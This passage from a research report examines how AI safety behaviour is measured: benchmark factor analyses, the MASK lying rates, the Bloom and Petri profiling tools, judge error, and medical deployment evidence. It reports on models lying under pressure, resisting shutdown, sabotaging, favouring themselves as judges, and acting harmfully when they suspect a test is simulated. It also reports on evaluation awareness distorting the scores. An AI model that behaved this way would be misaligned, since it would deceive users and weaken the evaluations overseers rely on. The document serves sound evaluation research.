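| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Moderately related to refusal strictness (0.65) |

The three factors explained 77% of the variance, while a single factor explained 47% and fitted the data poorly. One version of the analysis supported only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two and three. Either way, an average over the eight benchmarks would be misleading. A model could raise its score on several of them by refusing more requests of every kind, which would make it less useful.

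*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of shutdown, in 904 scenarios. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model should maintain its criticism unless the user offers evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 24 models from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human raters' average scores.

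Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. A single component explained 60.2% of the variance and the next only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%. The one exception was self-preservation, which was slightly negatively related to the first component.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results:

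| | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the factor analysis | 134, from very small to very large | 24 widely used models |
| Tests | Eight existing benchmarks | 37 behaviours in new scenarios |
| Grading | Each benchmark's own method | One model judge, one scale |

The choice of tests matters because an analysis can find a factor only if the tests cover it. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed one set of harmful requests and found a single dominant factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would probably have found fewer factors without the two truthfulness benchmarks.

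If one judge grades every scenario and favours a certain style of reply, models that write in that style will score well on everything. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agree more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

The 24 models also came from only nine developers, and models from one company tend to resemble each other. All three Mistral models ranked at the bottom, while Claude models ranked first and second. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the general factor may reflect developers training for many good behaviours at once, rather than a single underlying property. They also say the sample is small for 37 behaviours and that other researchers should repeat the study with more models.

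Petrova and Burden then checked whether their factor was just measuring capability. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the factor's correlation with the index was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the differences between models on the factor. This is the best recent evidence that more capable models behave better. With only 19 models, though, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, even if we treat models from the same company as independent.

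### Honesty and computing power

Accuracy and honesty are easy to confuse because a false statement can be either a mistake or a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates them by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. It defines a belief as an answer the model gives consistently to such questions, and a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to deceive.

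Each of the 1,500 test items has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers then asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and asked two more questions if it was a yes-or-no fact. A model judge extracted the claims from the responses, and a program compared those made under the first prompt with those made in the neutral answers. Among ten prominent models of the time, the lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

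Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. Training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

The second figure needs some care. It concerns computing power, which is not the same as capability, since a newer model can do more with less. The scoring may also favour weak models, because the researchers did not count a lie when a model had no consistent belief, and smaller models had consistent beliefs less often. These invented figures show how much this could matter:

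| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a consistent belief, out of 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Lies | 20 | 36 |
| Honesty score (share of items without a lie) | 80% | 64% |
| Lies as a share of items with a belief | 50% | 40% |

The large model gets the lower honesty score, although it lies less often when it has a belief to contradict. The correlation might therefore be weaker than −0.60 if the researchers counted only items on which a model had a belief. But the study gives no reason to expect honesty to improve with scale alone. Ren and colleagues think the more honest models score higher because of their developers' design choices and later training.

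### When a weak model looks safe

Some safety tests give good scores to models that are too weak to do harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The safest of 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 30.4% on a difficult science test with four options per question. The AgentHarm score doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying and failing, so it can't show whether a more capable version would be equally safe.

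The same model did badly on R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell if records of agents' actions are safe. It labelled only 4% of the safe records as safe. R-Judge's main score also has a weakness, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Whether safety appears to rise with capability can depend on which R-Judge measure a tester uses. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised.

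Results can also depend on which models are tested, and a study of only a few can show a strong trend by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records and doing well on AgentHarm, a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

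In the same study, a combined score for knowledge and science correlated at 0.60 with success at customer service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Another test of agents, *PropensityBench* (2025), found almost no relation (0.10) between safety and the ratings users gave models in blind comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the least safe. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated, but it was much safer than most models rated above it.

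### What a correlation of 0.8 tells a buyer

Even a strong correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual models. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other explains, so a correlation of 0.8 explains 64% and leaves 36% unexplained. The last column of this table shows how often the more capable of two randomly chosen models would also behave better, if both measures followed a bell curve.

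| Correlation | Unexplained variance | More capable model also behaves better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 53% |
| 0.72 | 48% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.8 between capability and safety, a buyer who picked the more capable of two models would get the worse-behaved one about a fifth of the time. The most capable model can also rank much lower on safety than on capability. If ten models have the same order on both, except that the most capable one is sixth on safety, the Spearman correlation is still 0.82.

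Petrova and Burden's results include exceptions like this. Google's flagship Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 70.9% of the scenarios, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini passed 79.2%. Mistral Large 3 passed 42.8%, slightly fewer than Mistral Small 3.2.

Buyers also usually compare a few of the best models, which are similar in capability, and this makes the correlation between capability and good behavior less useful. If the correlation is 0.8 across all models, but the candidates' capability scores are only a quarter as spread out, the correlation among the candidates falls to about 0.32. The more capable of two candidates would then behave better only about 60% of the time.

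A correlation also compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether the best one is good enough. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first in *Pressure Reveals Character* but failed 10% of the scenarios. It averaged 4.88 out of 5 for safety, which included refusing dangerous requests and protecting privacy, but only 4.03 for robustness, which included resisting users who tried to get around its safeguards. A bank that planned to let the public use the model would need to know its robustness score, however capable it was.

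## How is a behavioural profile made, and how far can it be trusted?

Capability scores can't replace measurements of behaviour, so a buyer needs someone to make those measurements. A behavioural profile lists them side by side instead of combining them into one score. Making a profile is like building a benchmark, but the tester has to create situations in which a behaviour could appear and usually has no answer key.

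### The steps

1. Specify the behaviour. "Sycophancy" is too vague to grade. "The agent withdraws a correct statement of company policy after a customer objects without giving a reason" tells a grader what to look for.
2. Write varied scenarios. Some customers should be angry and others polite, and some should be right, so that the test can tell good judgement from stubbornness.
3. Run each scenario several times, over several turns. An agent may hold its position after one objection and give in after the third.
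4. Grade the transcripts against written criteria. People can do this, but a model judge is cheaper when there are thousands of conversations.
5. Check the grades. People grade a sample without seeing the judge's scores, and the tester measures how well the two agree.
6. Report each property separately, with its spread over runs and scenarios.

The number of scenarios often matters more than the number of runs. With S scenarios and R runs of each, the variance of the average result is

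B / S + W / (S × R),

where B is the variance between the scenarios' long-run rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario shrink only the second term. In an extreme case, half of all possible scenarios always trigger the behaviour and half never do. A tester who runs 10 scenarios 50 times each then has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, while one who runs 500 scenarios once each has a margin of about 4. Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring consistency.

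### Bloom, a tool that automates the steps

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that does most of this work with language models. The user writes a "seed", a file that describes the behaviour and sets options such as the length of the conversations. It can include example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

| Stage | What happens |
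|---|---|
| Understanding | A model reads the description and any examples, and explains what to look for and why it matters |
| Ideation | A model writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the tested model |
| Rollout | A model plays the user and makes up the tools' responses while the tested model replies |
| Judgment | A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole set |

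The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. This cut-off can exaggerate or hide differences. A model that scores 6 every time has a rate of 0%, and one that scores 7 every time has a rate of 100%. Bloom can also report the average score, which would show how close these two models are.

The team tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each. The behaviours were validating users' delusions, committing sabotage when instructed to, resisting shutdown, and favouring itself when asked to be a neutral judge. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2 Thinking validated delusions in only 2% of conversations, but its rates for the other three behaviours ranged from 42% to 74%. A buyer who saw only the first figure would get the wrong impression of the model.

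To check that Bloom measures what it should, the researchers gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Bloom separated the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

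This was a fairly easy test because the secret instructions used the same description of the quirk that Bloom received, and many of the differences were large. With the inanimate objects, the rate went from almost 0% to about 70%. The test doesn't show whether Bloom can detect a small difference between two ordinary models.

Bloom also has limits that its developers acknowledge. The judge may be unable to tell whether a difficult piece of code works, so Bloom suits behaviours such as sycophancy better than correctness. Its simulated tools can't reproduce the consequences of real ones. Because Bloom normally writes new scenarios each time, it can't guarantee that two tests differ by exactly one word.

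Anthropic makes a companion tool, Petri, which looks for many kinds of bad behaviour in scenarios that researchers outline. Anthropic has since connected the two tools and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a newer version of Bloom that runs on Petri's software. PyPI's *recent updates for petri-bloom* (2026) lists a release from 23 April. Petri Bloom comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours and can vary each scenario, for instance by changing the user's name or adding emotional pressure. The judge also scores how realistic each scenario was and whether the tested model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

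### An invented example

This invented profile describes a customer service agent that can look up orders and pay refunds for an online furniture shop. Each row comes from three sets of 100 scenarios. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with people after correcting for chance (1 is perfect).

| Property (invented figures) | Result | Range over the three sets | Judge's agreement with people |
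|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same refund decision in all of five runs | 88% | 84–92% | No judge needed |
| Asks for a missing detail | 91% | 88–94% | 0.84 |
| Asks a needless question | 6% | 4–8% | 0.84 |
| Gives up a correct answer when the customer objects | 7% | 4–11% | 0.71 |
| Corrects a wrong answer when the customer objects | 82% | 76–88% | 0.71 |
| Pays a refund against policy | 3 minor, 1 severe | 0–3 per set | People checked every case |
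| Mentions that it may be in a test | 22% | 15–30% | 0.90 |

The profile would also name the exact model, instructions and tools, since the results apply only to that configuration.

Some properties are paired because improving on one can make an agent worse on the other. An agent that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the fourth row and get 0% on the fifth.

The percentages measure behaviour under test conditions, so they don't predict how often it will happen in the shop. The agent gave up 7% of its correct answers in a test where every customer objected. If only one customer in twenty objects, that becomes about 0.35% of conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly warns that its scores depend on how many of the scenarios give the behaviour a chance to appear. Those scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates.

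The single severe refund is also hard to interpret, because one case in 300 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, even if real conversations are just like the test.

### Do the tendencies last from one task to another?

A profile is more useful if a tendency measured in one kind of work also appears in another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for this consistency, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model steered a drone through wind and obstacles, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided money between safe and risky investments. It did each task 100 times under varying conditions.

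In every trial, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed its decisions on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). They then estimated the average decision at each level of stated danger. If x is the danger rating divided by 100 and E(x) is the expected decision, the model's risk attitude is the area under the curve:

risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A model that always made the most cautious decision would score 1, and one that always made the boldest would score 5. The aim is to distinguish a model that fails to detect danger from one that detects it and goes ahead anyway.

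Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task but the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money. The perfect agreement the researchers reported excludes Grok 4. With all six models included, the correlation between the drone ranking and either of the others was only 0.33.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the agreement, even though leaving out the one model that doesn't fit makes any result look better. If the three rankings were random, the chance that removing one model would leave the other five in the same order in all three is at most 1 in 2,400.

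The results support profiling for most of these models, but a tester can't assume that a tendency seen in one task will carry over to another. Grok was the boldest of the six models when flying a drone but the most cautious in the hospital task. The models' ranking by how sharply they reacted to rising danger also changed from task to task.

The measure may also capture how a model uses the rating scale. Suppose two models make identical decisions, but one habitually gives higher danger ratings. That model will look bolder, because it takes a risk that it rates at 80, while the other takes the same risk but rates it at 50. If a model gives high danger ratings in all three tasks, this habit could produce some of the stability that the researchers found.

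### Why not just ask the model?

A questionnaire would take far fewer resources than thousands of test conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines when 11 models' self-descriptions predict their behaviour. It uses two kinds of questionnaire, one on the "Big Five" broad personality traits, such as agreeableness, and one on attitudes and intentions towards a specific behaviour, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular card game.

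The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions and calculated the correlation between its questionnaire answers and its behaviour. The Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did better, but the results depended on whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation:

| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
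|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both arrangements, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The questionnaire probably influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because a model that has just written that it intends to resist group pressure still has that statement in its context when the pressure is applied. Conversations in actual use don't include a questionnaire.

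The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses. A buyer who relied on those statements to judge bias would draw the wrong conclusion.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link overall when the conversations were separate. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions steadier but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

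These correlations compare each model with itself under different settings, so they don't directly test whether a questionnaire could rank one model against another, as a buyer would want. But they give little reason to accept a model's description of itself in place of a behavioural test.

### How errors by the judge change the result

Simple agreement between a judge and a person can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. Suppose people find 5 unsafe transcripts in 100, and a judge labels all 100 safe. They agree on 95% of the transcripts, although the judge has found nothing. A chance-corrected statistic such as Cohen's kappa deals with this:

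kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that always answers "safe" would agree with these people 95% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share may be lower in the field as a whole. Three language models also classified the papers, and their judgements on this point mostly matched Caban's.

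Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 when scores decide whether a system goes into use, and 0.70 for other safety scoring. The furniture shop's sycophancy figures have an agreement of 0.71, so by that standard they would be good enough for research but not for approving the agent.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the rate of a rare behaviour. If the true rate is r, and the judge catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured rate is

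r × s + (1 − r) × f.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts. An agent that misbehaves in 2% of conversations will have a measured rate of 6.7%, and one that misbehaves in 4% will have a measured rate of 8.4%. The second agent misbehaves twice as often, but its measured rate is only about a quarter higher. Having people check every flagged transcript would remove the false alarms but would not find the missed cases.

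The choice of judge makes a large difference. Bloom's developers graded 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The Claude models may have an advantage here, because Gupta and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by studying Claude's mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and about three transcripts per behaviour is too few to show that a judge is reliable on any one behaviour.

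A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the right elicitation rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would put them in the same order, but it would raise every 5 and 6 to the cut-off of 7 or above. The team also checked how often the judge and the people put a transcript in the same band (low, medium or high). Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often in the low and high bands.

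In Bloom's comparison of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the users and graded the replies. Claude models had the lowest rates of the tested behaviours overall. The judge may have favoured them, though it gave its own model a rate of 85% for resisting shutdown, one of the highest in the test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used judges from three companies, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias.

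Errors can also enter a profile before grading. Caban cites a study of simulated customers in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A profile based on simulated customers may therefore describe the agent's behaviour more accurately for some of a company's real customers than for others.

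Caban suggests multiplying the shares of valid information kept at each stage. If the tasks keep 70%, the simulated users 80% and the judge 75%, only 42% is left. This rule of thumb explains why even an excellent judge cannot make up for unrealistic simulated users. It is unproven, though, and the judge's share could not be quantified for any of the benchmarks in the survey.

### How the format changes the score

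A safety score also depends on the form of the test. The abstention and sycophancy results discussed earlier changed with small details of the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues measured how format affected self-preference in four Claude models. In the basic test, a model chose the best of several items, one of which was labelled as the model's own work. The models favoured the item labelled as theirs more often when Bloom was shown one example of this set-up. They tended to favour it less often in longer conversations, because they had a chance to take back their first choice.

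The researchers then compared the models' rankings under different formats with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement:

| What the researchers changed | Agreement between rankings (W) |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | 0.66 |
| Length of the conversation | 0.63 |
| How much the testing model reasoned | 0.38 |

In its announcement of Bloom, Anthropic says that rankings stayed largely consistent. That is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed the least bias in nearly every version of the test. The other three models changed rank considerably when the testing model used more or less reasoning, so that setting could have changed which of them a buyer chose. The agreement figures are rough because they cover only four models and one behaviour.

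Scores also depend on which model plays the user. One of the ten secret quirks was growing steadily more peppy during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the average scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point out of ten, compared with about six when other models played the user. A low score can therefore mean that the tester failed to draw out the behaviour. Two models can be compared fairly only if both were tested in the same format, and a result that holds in several formats deserves more trust.

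### When the profile becomes a target

If buyers choose systems by their profiles, developers have a reason to improve those profiles. That is useful when the behaviour itself improves, but a developer can also raise the score by training on the test's scenarios or similar ones. Suppose a model gives up correct answers in 30% of arguments, both in the test and in real use. After training on the test's public scenarios, it might do so in 3% of test arguments and 25% of real ones. The rate in the profile would then fall by nine-tenths, although the rate in real use had fallen by only a sixth.

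This can happen by accident. Anthropic warns that evaluations can end up in the training data of new models, which is partly why it designed Bloom to write new scenarios on each run. New scenarios prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they may share a recognisable style. Bloom is open-source, so a developer could also generate thousands of its scenarios and train on them.

A developer can even fit a model to a profile without training on it. If a company makes ten candidate versions and releases the one with the best profile, part of that version's lead will be luck, and part may be due to quirks of the test. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a sensible use of the tool, but if the company also uses the scores to decide what to change, they become weaker independent evidence about Claude.

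Private scenarios, like those in Gray Swan's cheating tests, make it harder for a developer to fit a model to the test. A buyer can also have different people write a second, private set of scenarios for the same behaviour. If a new model does much better than its predecessor on the public set but not on the private one, the developer has probably fitted it to the public test. A single model's lower score on the private set would be weaker evidence, because those scenarios may be harder.

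### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters more for behaviour than for ability, because recognising a test may lead a model to act more carefully than usual but doesn't help it solve a problem that is too hard for it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests, its measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it rarely suspects a test in real use, its rate there will be close to 10%. More test runs would narrow the margin of error around 2.8% without bringing the figure closer to 10%.

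Every behavioural test before release has this problem, because the situations are artificial and the model may notice signs that they are. Monitoring a system in use can catch some of what these tests miss, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Testers can remove some of the clues that a scenario is a test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a program that sent implausible messages back for revision before the tested model saw them. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. An add-on to Petri 3.0 goes further by testing the model with the instructions and software used in its actual product.

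Some clues are part of the test itself. To find out whether an agent will misuse confidential files, a tester has to give it access to some. When Anthropic made such temptations less obvious, some models missed them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour didn't necessarily mean those models were safer.

Anthropic refined the scenarios by checking whether models said they suspected a test, and it has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduced awareness that models did not state. A tester who discards every transcript in which the model mentions a test will therefore still keep some in which it recognised one. The remaining scenarios may also differ from the discarded ones in other ways, such as offering weaker temptations.

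It is harder to establish how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour than how often that awareness occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal signals. The analysis linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how to adjust the other scores.

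Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often acted harmfully while reasoning that the people affected were simulated. This included situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The paper recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

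## What evidence should come before high-stakes use?

A behavioural profile describes what a system does in situations that testers invented. A hospital or an airline also needs to know what will happen with its own patients or passengers. Medicine has the most experience with this gap, but much of its research on language models still doesn't address it. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of studies of health language models used real patient data.

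In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals should use benchmarks only to find promising systems. They think hospitals should rely on other evidence, such as prospective studies, when deciding whether to put a system into use. A prospective study follows new cases as they arrive instead of using old records, as a retrospective test does.

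### Systems that did well in tests and badly in use

The first two examples in this table come from *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The third is a study by Bean and others, which Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues discuss in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026).

| System | Early result | Later or more realistic result |
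|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection | AUROC of 0.76–0.83, according to the company | AUROC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays |
| IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments | Agreed with specialists on up to 96% of lung cancer cases | Agreed on 48.9% of colon cancer cases in a Korean study |
| Language models as medical assistants | 95% in evaluation | 34% with real users |

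AUROC measures how well the Epic model's risk scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it. At its alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The Watson evidence is weaker because it compares one cancer with another and measures agreement with specialists, who can be wrong.

Some of the Epic model's apparent skill may have come from the doctors' own judgment. Hospital records reflect what clinicians suspect, for example when they order a blood test, and a model can learn to use these clues as signs of the disease. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that an early version's AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when predictions made after treatment planning were excluded. Warnings that late give doctors little new information, but they still count as successes in a retrospective test.

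Raman and colleagues blame the assumptions behind medical benchmarks rather than poor design. Some assumptions are about the task. A benchmark may supply a complete, clearly written case, while a worried person may forget to mention an important symptom. Others are about the outcome, such as that better answers lead to better health. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), the paper behind their article, argues that no benchmark can settle whether a substitute measure like answer quality matches the real outcome. It contrasts health care with coding, where testers can reproduce much of the work in a closed environment. Benchmarks probably deserve more weight in coding.

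A good average score can also hide poor performance on hard cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a system that did well in a common retrospective test, matching the original clinicians on 67.6% of decisions about fluids and 90.5% of decisions about drugs that raise blood pressure. But it could give poor recommendations in complex cases, where doctors might need help most.

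One version of the clinical position paper's abstract says that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness for use. The conference version of *Position* says that they "often tell us very little" about it. The milder claim is enough to support the recommendation and is easier to defend, since a hospital does learn something from a test on its own recent cases. Zhang and colleagues add that some systems with modest scores have helped patients, so choosing candidates by benchmark can also exclude useful ones.

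### A trial with 106,000 women

In January 2026, The Lancet published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), the kind of study recommended in the position paper. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their scans read either by two radiologists in the usual way or by radiologists with help from AI.

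The radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those who didn't, and did not raise more false alarms. To calculate these percentages, the researchers also had to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group.

A benchmark of stored scans could measure how well the software spots tumours, but not whether radiologists would act on a correct warning or stop looking carefully at scans the software had marked as low risk. The trial measured the combined effect of the software, the radiologists and the screening procedure, so it doesn't show that AI could read the scans alone.

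The 12% difference was not statistically significant, even in such a large trial. Interval cancers are rare, at fewer than 2 per 1,000 women in this trial, so chance could produce a difference of that size. Anyone who wants to show that an AI system seldom causes serious harm faces the same difficulty.

### How many clean trials does a low failure rate take?

Suppose an agent has a chance p of a serious failure on each task. The chance that it gets through n independent tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. If a tester sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

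(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The last column assumes that a person checks every result for $5, as in the earlier examples.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $15 billion |

Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,750 if one does. A good agent can also fail the test by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

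The trials must also be independent. Succeeding on all 130 of the Princeton study's airline runs would suggest that an agent's failure rate is below 2.3%. But those runs covered only 26 tasks, and if the agent does the same thing every time it repeats a task, the same result would suggest only that the rate is below about 11%.

The last row of the table corresponds to the US aviation target mentioned earlier, if each flight hour counts as a trial. Because nobody flies three billion hours before approving an aircraft, engineers combine tests with analysis of how parts can fail, and add backups. AI developers can't yet trace a language model's failures to its parts in the same way, but they can limit what the model can do. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program.

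Suppose a shop's agent attempts a forbidden refund once in 1,000 tasks, and a separate program blocks 99% of those attempts. One task in 100,000 would end in a forbidden refund, and the shop could test the agent and the program separately. This calculation fails if the program tends to miss the same cases as the agent. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that copies of the same model often fail together, so this is a particular risk when the program is another copy of the agent's model.

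### When the test cases differ from real ones

The 3/n bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 ordinary requests without a failure, but 5% of real requests are of a kind that the testers left out, and the agent fails one in ten of those. Its failure rate in use is at least 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, five times the 0.1% bound. Passing another 100,000 ordinary requests would lower the bound without detecting these failures.

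In general, if a share s of real cases is missing from the test and the system fails a share f of them, the true failure rate is at most about

(1 − s) × 3/n + s × f.

More testing shrinks only the first term. The tester doesn't know f and often doesn't know s. The simulated users and recognisable tests discussed earlier create the same problem.

Testing can take fewer trials if we know which requests could lead to serious harm. If only 1% of requests involve an action that could do serious harm, 300 clean trials of those requests show a failure rate below 1% among them, or below 1 in 10,000 overall. A random sample of all requests would need 30,000 clean trials to show the same thing. The smaller test is enough only if the other 99% of requests could not do serious harm.

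### Thresholds and levels of autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety, which an agent must reach before it moves from a closed pilot to real work. Setting these minimums before testing makes it harder to overrule a warning on the grounds that users like the product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The researchers don't propose figures, which would have to depend on how serious an error would be.

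They also want stricter requirements for agents that work with less supervision. They suggest that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it work alone.

A human reviewer only helps if they notice the errors. If an agent makes 10 errors, a reviewer who catches 90% of them leaves 1, while one who catches half leaves 5. Tests of a supervised system should therefore include the supervisor. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing a person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If pharmacists make 40 errors per 1,000 prescriptions without AI and 45 with it, using the AI does harm even if it scores well by itself.

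*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) organises the evaluation of medical models in a similar way. For the invented furniture shop described earlier, the levels might look like this:

| What the agent may do | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|
| Draft replies that a person edits and sends | A trial that counts the errors the person misses |
| Pay refunds of up to $50 alone | Repeated runs, tests with insistent customers, and later checks on a sample of real refunds |
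| Pay refunds of any size alone | All of the above, plus thousands of clean trials on large refunds |

The Princeton researchers sent similar proposals to NIST in March 2026, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026). They ask for repeated runs to be a basic requirement of testing rather than optional. They want testers to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and to publish transcripts so outsiders can check an agent's steps. They also want claims about a system to state whether a person will review its work.

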